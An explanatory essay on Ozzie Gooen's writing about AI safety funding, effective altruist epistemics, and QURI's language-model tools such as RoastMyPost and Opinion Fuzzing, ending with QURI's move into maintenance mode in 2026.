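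In December 2024 Gooen wrote more bluntly that Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on drawing people into AI safety but offered surprisingly little support for technical research, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Will Aldred, a Forum member, thought this was unfair as well as inefficient, because young people heard that they could contribute if they learned the skills, then found no money for the work. Gooen wanted somebody to warn newcomers but wasn't sure who would feel responsible.

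Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical safety at Open Philanthropy, largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical giving too much for a year or two. But when his colleagues looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding. He was building a new team and expected to publish an open call within a few months.

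Open Philanthropy made that call in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, planning to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available for good applications. Coefficient Giving reports making more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million the year before. By early 2025 it considered funding and talent the main bottlenecks, because better AI had made safety experiments more tractable. The new team and its call support Gooen's complaint about thin grantmaking. The shortage of ready projects that Favaloro described may also have been real, but it eased quickly once researchers knew they could apply for money.

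It is harder to tell whether a dollar did more in 2024. Money usually does more when other funding is scarce, and technical grants more than tripled the next year. Berger's letter also gives the example of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that got an early grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. But Berger chose MATS because it succeeded, and later donors could fund research that the models of 2024 were too weak to support.

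### From 20% to 15%

In his December 2024 take, Gooen also asked how much good this work could do. He wants to help the world more than 20 years from now, and AI safety seemed the main way to do that, though he found the field "a bit of a mess". He thought there was about a 40% chance that the existential risk from AI over the next 20 years was below 20%, and supposed that everyone working on AI safety in effective altruism might together cut that risk to 15%. He described this as a gain of about 5% in the expected value of the world.

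The 5% is five percentage points of probability, here a drop in the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, which removes a quarter of the risk. If a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 and a future with one is worth 0, the expected value rises from 80 to 85. That gain is 5% of the value of a good future and 6.25% of the starting expected value. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the reduction would save about 400 million lives in expectation, not counting later generations.

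Gooen agreed that this was "a whole lot" but worried that it was not ambitious enough for such a capable group. In this model, even removing all of the risk would raise the value only from 80 to 100. Making every surviving future 6.25% better would match the movement's five points, because 80% of 106.25 is 85. He thought many groups might manage a gain of that size, and he hoped that better public reasoning might make larger gains possible.

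The comparison depends heavily on the starting risk, and Gooen's numbers come from the part of his forecast in which AI safety looks least valuable. He gave a 60% chance that the risk was 20% or more. If it were 50% and the same effort removed a quarter of it, the expected value would rise from 50 to 62.5, and the surviving futures would have to be 25% better to match that.

### The team that closed

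Funders need comparisons like this to choose between causes, so Gooen was "a bit sad" to learn that Coefficient Giving had closed its cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks in mid-2025. He follows Coefficient Giving, the main funder, closely, but he had seen no public announcement and suspected that outsiders had missed other changes too. Most of the staff seemed to have moved elsewhere in the organisation, so this was far milder than the closure he had imagined in March.

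The team's former lead replied that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". Despite its name, it did little of what most people would call cause prioritisation. On the global health side, a separate team can study an unfamiliar subject and build a numerical model. In catastrophic risks, the grantmaking teams already had wide remits, more expertise and better contacts, so the central team helped with assorted projects and tried to improve how colleagues evaluated grants. The leadership decided that the central team's members would be more useful elsewhere. A second research team, which worked on big-picture worldview questions, wound down in the same half-year because its members left for other jobs.

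A commenter asked whether this showed that less prioritisation was going on. Gooen claimed only that it was some evidence against certain ambitious projects being under way. He thought these projects would probably need a whole team, and he couldn't see who else would do them. He also thought Coefficient Giving was probably improving on average.

Berger's letter supports part of Gooen's concern. Several of the longest-serving AI strategy researchers left in 2025, and Coefficient Giving sees a growing need for people who can turn outside research into a plan for grants. It may rebuild an AI research team in 2026. The former lead's explanation suggests such a team would need to work closely with the grantmakers, which is narrower work than Gooen's large projects.

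### Who pays now

Since Gooen's complaints, money for AI safety has grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives these estimates of what each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
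| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

The totals are roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%, or to 62% without the OpenAI Foundation's grants, which the foundation had not yet listed publicly.

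The table makes the sources of money look more separate than they are. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn used to finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds alone, but Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million in its 2026 round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons. Having several funds does give applicants more sets of judges, so one grantmaker's silent grudge matters less, but if Moskovitz changed his mind, several funds would suffer at once. Coefficient Giving got over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, so it still depends on Good Ventures for about 80% of its money.

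Some researchers have several backers. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI won its 2025 commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations. The programme offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million and lists projects that the funder wants to exist. Gooen had asked for funders who make sure that key projects happen. The Long-Term Future Fund, which he had recommended to the donor with $50,000, announced in August 2026 that it was closing.

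Anthropic's staff may be the largest new source of funding. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the founders' pledge in January. NDTV quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that employees had also promised shares "worth billions at current prices", which the company would match. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that Coefficient Giving's funds, which seek donors of more than $250,000 a year, will tempt newly rich effective altruists who have little free time. If many of them give through these funds, the same people will still decide where the money goes, even though it comes from more donors.

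It could also revive the silent grudges Gooen describes, because a safety group funded by Anthropic fortunes may hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund also reports that Coefficient Giving now donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Neither precaution helps CEA or the Forum find new donors. Donors who want to make AI safer can fund research directly, and Anthropic's leaders have their own reasons to keep their distance from effective altruism.

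## Gooen on how the community reasons and what language models could add

Gooen credited effective altruists with cutting AI risk from 20% to 15%, and he hoped that better reasoning could do more good than that. He calls the subject "epistemics", meaning how well people and institutions form true beliefs and sound judgments. In some of his takes he criticises the movement's habits of discussion, and in others he proposes software that might help.

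### How confident to sound

In September 2021, as several summer research fellowships were ending, Gooen was seeing the fellows' pitches, and most looked confident and impressive. This bothered him because many of the most senior people he knew in longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a main moral priority) were "really confused about stuff", and he was often sceptical of anyone who wasn't. He didn't want a junior researcher to try to say what the EU should do about existential risks. He thought a better proposal would summarise what a few people think so far, add some considerations they had missed, and admit to being very unsure.

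He suspected the fellows thought they had to make bold claims to stand out. He believed this wasn't true at many effective altruist organisations, though it might be at universities. He also didn't want to shame people who need to sound impressive to stay in research, so he hoped for a culture that rewards well-judged confidence. That seems fairer than asking individual applicants to be humble, since the first to try it may lose the job. But an EU official won't learn what to do from a cautious summary, and somebody eventually has to make a recommendation.

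Gooen also saw a downside to always sounding reasonable. In December 2021 he considered posting under several labelled identities, such as "Angry Ozzie Gooen" and "Tech Bro Ozzie Gooen". He took the idea from musicians like MF Doom, who released albums under different names and used some of those names to criticise the others. Readers could know Gooen was behind all his identities and still expect something different from each.

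By August 2023 Gooen was objecting to posts that say "EA should" or "EA needs to" do something. He complained that effective altruism isn't an agent, and he thought these words implied a yes-or-no answer and very high confidence. Thousands of projects might be worth doing, and he didn't want thousands of posts loudly demanding them. He preferred titles like "Benefits of X" or "Doing X would be high-EV" (high expected value). When a reader asked for examples, he found one recent post and eight older ones, including "EA needs consultancies" and "EA needs more humor". He admitted that there hadn't been many lately, which weakened his claim that they were a trend.

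Brad West, a Forum member, strongly disagreed. He thought effective altruists hedge too much, and that someone who believes neglecting an idea would be very imprudent should say so forcefully. He advocates "Profit for Good", companies in which charities hold the vast majority of the shares, and believes effective charities will miss out on an enormous amount of money if the movement ignores the idea.

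West is right that readers can't learn how strongly he feels from a title like "Benefits of Profit for Good". But they don't learn much from "must" either if every advocate uses it. If West estimated how much money the idea would raise and gave a probability, he could be as forceful as he likes and Gooen would have something to check.

### What the Forum is for

In June 2024, Gooen worried that the EA Forum played only a small part in work on existential risks. He saw very little on it about biological threats, little about AI governance and few updates from grantmakers. Discussion of technical AI safety, he noted, had mostly gone to LessWrong. He thought some other important discussions had moved to private Slack channels or weren't happening at all.

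Ryan Greenblatt replied that he rarely posts on the Forum because the discussion "typically seems mediocre at best", especially on existential risk. When someone asked for remedies, he said with low confidence that he was tempted by a more exclusive forum, or a split into more and less exclusive versions. Jeff Kaufman doubted that enough Forum readers were interested in his technical posts on biological threats, and he was less keen to write more because his comments on community disputes scored far higher.

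Gooen called this a "doom loop". If technical posts get little attention, their authors post less, and the remaining readers are increasingly those who came for the controversy. He wanted the Forum to give such posts more prominence. That would help Kaufman more than exclusivity would, because Kaufman was already short of readers. Gooen later accepted that the Forum was quiet partly because it was the middle of the year.

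In June 2025 Gooen published *A Defense of Mid-Tier EA/LW Writing* ("LW" is LessWrong). Judging by its title alone, his view differs quite a bit from Greenblatt's. With 125 points, it is the highest-scoring of the twenty posts he published between June 2024 and June 2026. Defending middling posts is fairly consistent with his wish for more serious work on the Forum. The tentative summaries he recommended to junior researchers in 2021 would seldom be outstanding, and neither would most of the early drafts he wants people to move from private documents into quick takes, so a forum that welcomed only excellent writing would lose both.

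### Rivals who could help each other

Gooen found the movement welcoming in many ways but his own professional circles rather standoffish. In March 2025 he wrote that people there hesitate to share ideas, help one another or praise one another's work. He blamed scarce funding, which makes forecasting groups compete for the same grants, and personality, since many successful thinkers are disagreeable, introverted and absorbed in their own projects. He included himself, and felt bad that he probably helped others in his field less than he should.

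As a result, Gooen thought, people could easily go 10 to 30 years while collaborating with essentially no one. A field ends up with "20 different sets of jargon" and overlapping ideas that nobody has combined, and newcomers miss out on mentors. If he were funding such a field, he would make fixing these incentives a priority. More money alone might not be enough, because he blames temperament as well as scarcity. A funder could, for instance, pay two rival groups for a joint project, so that neither risks its grant by helping the other.

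### Scoring politeness

In the same month, Gooen proposed using language models to change incentives on forums. He thought people undervalue signs of empathy and appreciation online. A model could rank commenters by politeness and display the top ten, perhaps with weekly rewards, or estimate how encouraging or discouraging each comment was. He also wanted to see whether his own comments made people feel better than they had the year before.

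Zach Stein-Perlman, a Forum member, agreed that positive comments are in short supply but thought the scheme would spoil them. If writers earn points for praise, the people they praise have reason to doubt that it is sincere, especially if they already feel like impostors. Gooen replied that forums already reward niceness but do it badly, because people are extra nice to the powerful and mean to outsiders. He wanted to experiment with something better and adjust it as people responded.

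Cullen, another member, had upvoted the idea but suggested three reasons why others might object:

- People should be polite enough, not as polite as possible.
- A system that polices tone can easily end up policing uncomfortable ideas, and language models have political leanings of their own.
- Some conduct is bad enough to deserve an impolite response.

Gooen's wish to track his own comments is much easier to defend than the public ranking, and it holds up against most of these objections if nobody else sees the score. He would gain nothing by flattering people, so they would have no new reason to distrust his praise, and he could ignore the model when he meant to be harsh.

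### From stored models to answers on demand

Gooen had a larger use for language models in mind at QURI. In February 2025 he said he had substantially changed his view of what QURI should work on, mainly because the models had improved so quickly.

QURI's earlier strategy was to build highly structured numerical models and keep them available in a stable form that other programs could use. Human forecasters could work on the models together and have their forecasts scored by formal rules, and parts of the models could be reused in later estimates. For example, someone might build a model of OpenAI's revenue, and others could use it in their own estimates of AI spending.

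Gooen now thought that a good AI system could produce most of this when somebody asked for it. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before any question arrives, the system does a lot of research and saves short notes on what it has learned.
2. A user asks something specific, such as what OpenAI will earn in a certain year.
3. The system finds the relevant notes. In Gooen's example, a note lists two crucial considerations for estimating OpenAI's revenue and names a Twitter account that is a surprisingly good source of data.
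4. It writes a mathematical model for that question, if it needs one, and gives a forecast.

He called the work done after the question arrives the "last mile". The system should save whatever is expensive to find and useful for many questions, and recreate whatever is cheap. If an insight costs $500 to discover and 200 later questions use it, saving it brings the cost down to $2.50 a question. If a language model can write a revenue model for 10 cents, keeping the revenue model saves at most $20 over the same 200 questions, and someone has to update it.

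Stored forecasts do have the advantage that anyone can later compare them with what happened. For a system that answers on demand, someone would have to create a similar record by asking it a fixed set of questions in advance and keeping the answers.

### A wiki written by Claude

As an experiment, Gooen also had language models write an entire wiki of background material on longtermism, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The wiki focuses on AI and is meant to represent roughly the view of a typical longtermist. Claude rates each page's importance and fills the pages with estimates, models and diagrams. Gooen warned that any percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

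The Longterm Wiki page on RoastMyPost, one of Gooen's own tools, shows why readers need the warning. Claude rates the tool's practical impact as "Growing", but the only evidence beside the rating is that the tool is useful for checking research posts before publication, which doesn't show growth. The "Experimental" rating for technical maturity has better support because Gooen admits that the tool raises many false alarms, but it mostly repeats his own assessment.

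He asked readers for feedback on one part of the project, a diagram that runs from "root factors" through "ultimate scenarios" to "ultimate outcomes" during the arrival of transformative AI. He had changed some standard categories, renaming "accident risk" as "AI takeover" and "misuse risk" as "human-caused catastrophe", and splitting "systemic risk" into several parts, chiefly "long-term lock-in".

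One reader loved the project but thought the diagram needed a layer of philosophical assumptions before the outcomes, because definitions of existential catastrophe depend on many such assumptions. For example, a permanent world government that keeps everyone comfortable but unfree is a catastrophe on some moral views but not on others. The reader also objected that the diagram showed governance as only a subcomponent, although it can control nearly everything else at the top level.

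Gooen called these good points but worried that a philosophical layer would quickly become overwhelming. He preferred to start with what matters for his audience's decisions. He added that many critical things were "just subcomponents" in such a high-level diagram, and that he'd like to make more detailed ones. This answers the complaint about governance only if readers don't treat an item's position in the diagram as a sign of its importance, and they probably will if they see only the top row.

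### RoastMyPost

QURI released RoastMyPost in December 2025. As Gooen (2025), in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, explained, a user submits a blog post or research document, chooses some automatic checkers, waits one to five minutes and reads their comments beside the text. The main checkers work in different ways:

| Checker | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches the web with Perplexity, an AI search service, then judges the claim | Often lacks context |
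| Fallacies | Looks for a list of common reasoning errors | Overly critical; no web search |
| Forecasts | Turns a prediction into an explicit question and compares the author's percentage with an AI forecast | Handles only yes-or-no predictions with percentages |
| Mathematics | Calculates the result, or asks a language model if that fails | Mostly simple arithmetic |
| Links | Tests whether the web page exists | Doesn't check that the page is relevant |
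| Spelling | Decides between British and American usage, then asks a language model for mistakes | Often confuses the two |

Most of these cut the document into chunks and examine each one separately, usually with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is quick and cheap, but a claim and its justification may end up in different chunks. The fallacy check has a last step that reads the whole post and deletes unjustified comments.

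Gooen published no accuracy figures, so the best evidence of the tool's accuracy comes from people who tried it on their own writing. Aidan Kankyoku found that most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings. The fallacy checker flagged a sentence in his introduction as a hasty generalisation, though most of the post went on to support it. The fact checker produced the claim that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen thought it had mixed up the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time.

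In the replies to *Announcing RoastMyPost* on LessWrong, one user reported that the tool found two real problems, a stray "the" and a misstatement about how language models work, but also repeatedly flagged leaps of logic that the second half of the post being checked justified. Another found it excellent for typos but got more use out of prompting Claude. A third reported that the fallacy checker wrongly flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent. David Reinstein found the tool useful for both posts and research evaluations, and Anthony DiGiovanni thought the false alarms at least showed how readers might misunderstand him.

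Gooen had chosen to show too many errors rather than too few. But most claims in a careful post are true, so most of the warnings can be false. Suppose 5 of a post's 100 claims are wrong. If a checker catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the other 95, then 10 of its 14 warnings are false, and the author has to investigate all 14. Kankyoku similarly argued that a checker that confirms true facts isn't much help unless it also finds a significant number of false ones.

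Better models should reduce these mistakes, and Sonnet 4.5 is now well behind the best. Gooen tried the stronger Opus 4.5 on fallacies, and the results seemed a bit better, but it cost much more. He guessed that a deep review by an AI agent might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words, which is still far less than paying an expert for an afternoon to review a report that many people will rely on.

### Opinion Fuzzing

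Language models also have the weakness that they can change their answer when someone rewords the question. Two days after releasing RoastMyPost, Gooen proposed a way to handle this. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on prompts with different wording but the same meaning. Even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were substantially sensitive to the wording.

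In *Opinion Fuzzing* (Gooen, 2025), he suggests varying the question and studying how the answers change. In software testing, "fuzzing" means feeding a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. In his invented example, a single query to Claude gives a 65% chance that American solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Gooen would instead write the question in 20 ways and put each version to 5 models, with each model playing 4 roles, such as an energy analyst or a climate investor, for a total of 400 answers.

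In the example, the answers range from 35% to 85%, with a median of 62%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 points. Adjusting for such biases gives the user a range of 55% to 65%. The single answer was already within that range, but the user now knows how much the wording can change it.

Cost is hardly an obstacle. At December 2025 prices, 400 short answers cost about $3.80 from Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 cents from DeepSeek V3.2. Gooen also sketched a version in which one model would plan the experiment, ask roughly 50 varied questions, look for oddities and use another 300 queries to investigate them.

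Gooen's best evidence comes from forecasting contests for AI systems on the website Metaculus. *Opinion Fuzzing* describes how the winner in late 2024 collected three forecasts from GPT-4o and five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. In a survey, 76% of that contest's prize winners reported averaging repeated answers or taking the median. This is good evidence for combining answers, but not for adding invented experts, which Gooen wants to test before recommending.

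In a small trial of his own, Gooen asked various models whether there was at least a 10% chance that by 2030 the United States would no longer count as a democracy in an index published by *The Economist*. Showing them a particular article changed many of their answers, while critical comments on the article had little effect. The trial can't show whether the models were right to be persuaded, since nobody yet knows the outcome.

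Gooen's main caveat is that models share training data and therefore mistakes. If each answer is typically off by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of 400 answers is typically off by only half a point. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, hardly better than the 8 points from averaging four answers. Hundreds of queries can therefore reveal a lot about how wording affects the models without making the forecast much more accurate.

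He also leaves open what background research the models should do first. The saved insights he described in February would supply some of it, but QURI never built a system combining the two ideas.

### QURI stops building

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) that QURI would do no new research or software development. He wrote that he had recently felt constrained by computing budgets and had become more concerned that transformative AI might arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety, and after much deliberation he judged that he could do more good there. Eighteen months earlier, he was staying out of technical safety work, partly because he was unsure what would help.

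His new strategy had also made QURI more dependent on computing power. A small nonprofit can maintain a spreadsheet like Guesstimate cheaply, but the better versions of RoastMyPost and Opinion Fuzzing needed many more calls to expensive models. By then QURI was mainly Gooen. As language models improved, he became less sure that a large company would see enough value in Squiggle.

Money was another difficulty, though he didn't list it among his reasons for leaving. When a reader named Dawn offered to take over QURI with about $1 million over two years, Gooen warned that he had found it hard to raise even much less. The FTX Future Fund had been interested in this kind of work, and Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, but both closed fairly quickly. He also told Dawn that QURI had little to take over besides its software, a simple brand and a small community that knew its history.

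Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will keep running, with enough committed money for at least four years of basic upkeep. QURI is closing two older forecasting projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working. Gooen remains president of QURI's board but thinks he is unlikely to return full-time. In the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he released a collection of old drafts and notes from his private Google Docs, some dating back to 2017. He had Claude organise and summarise them.
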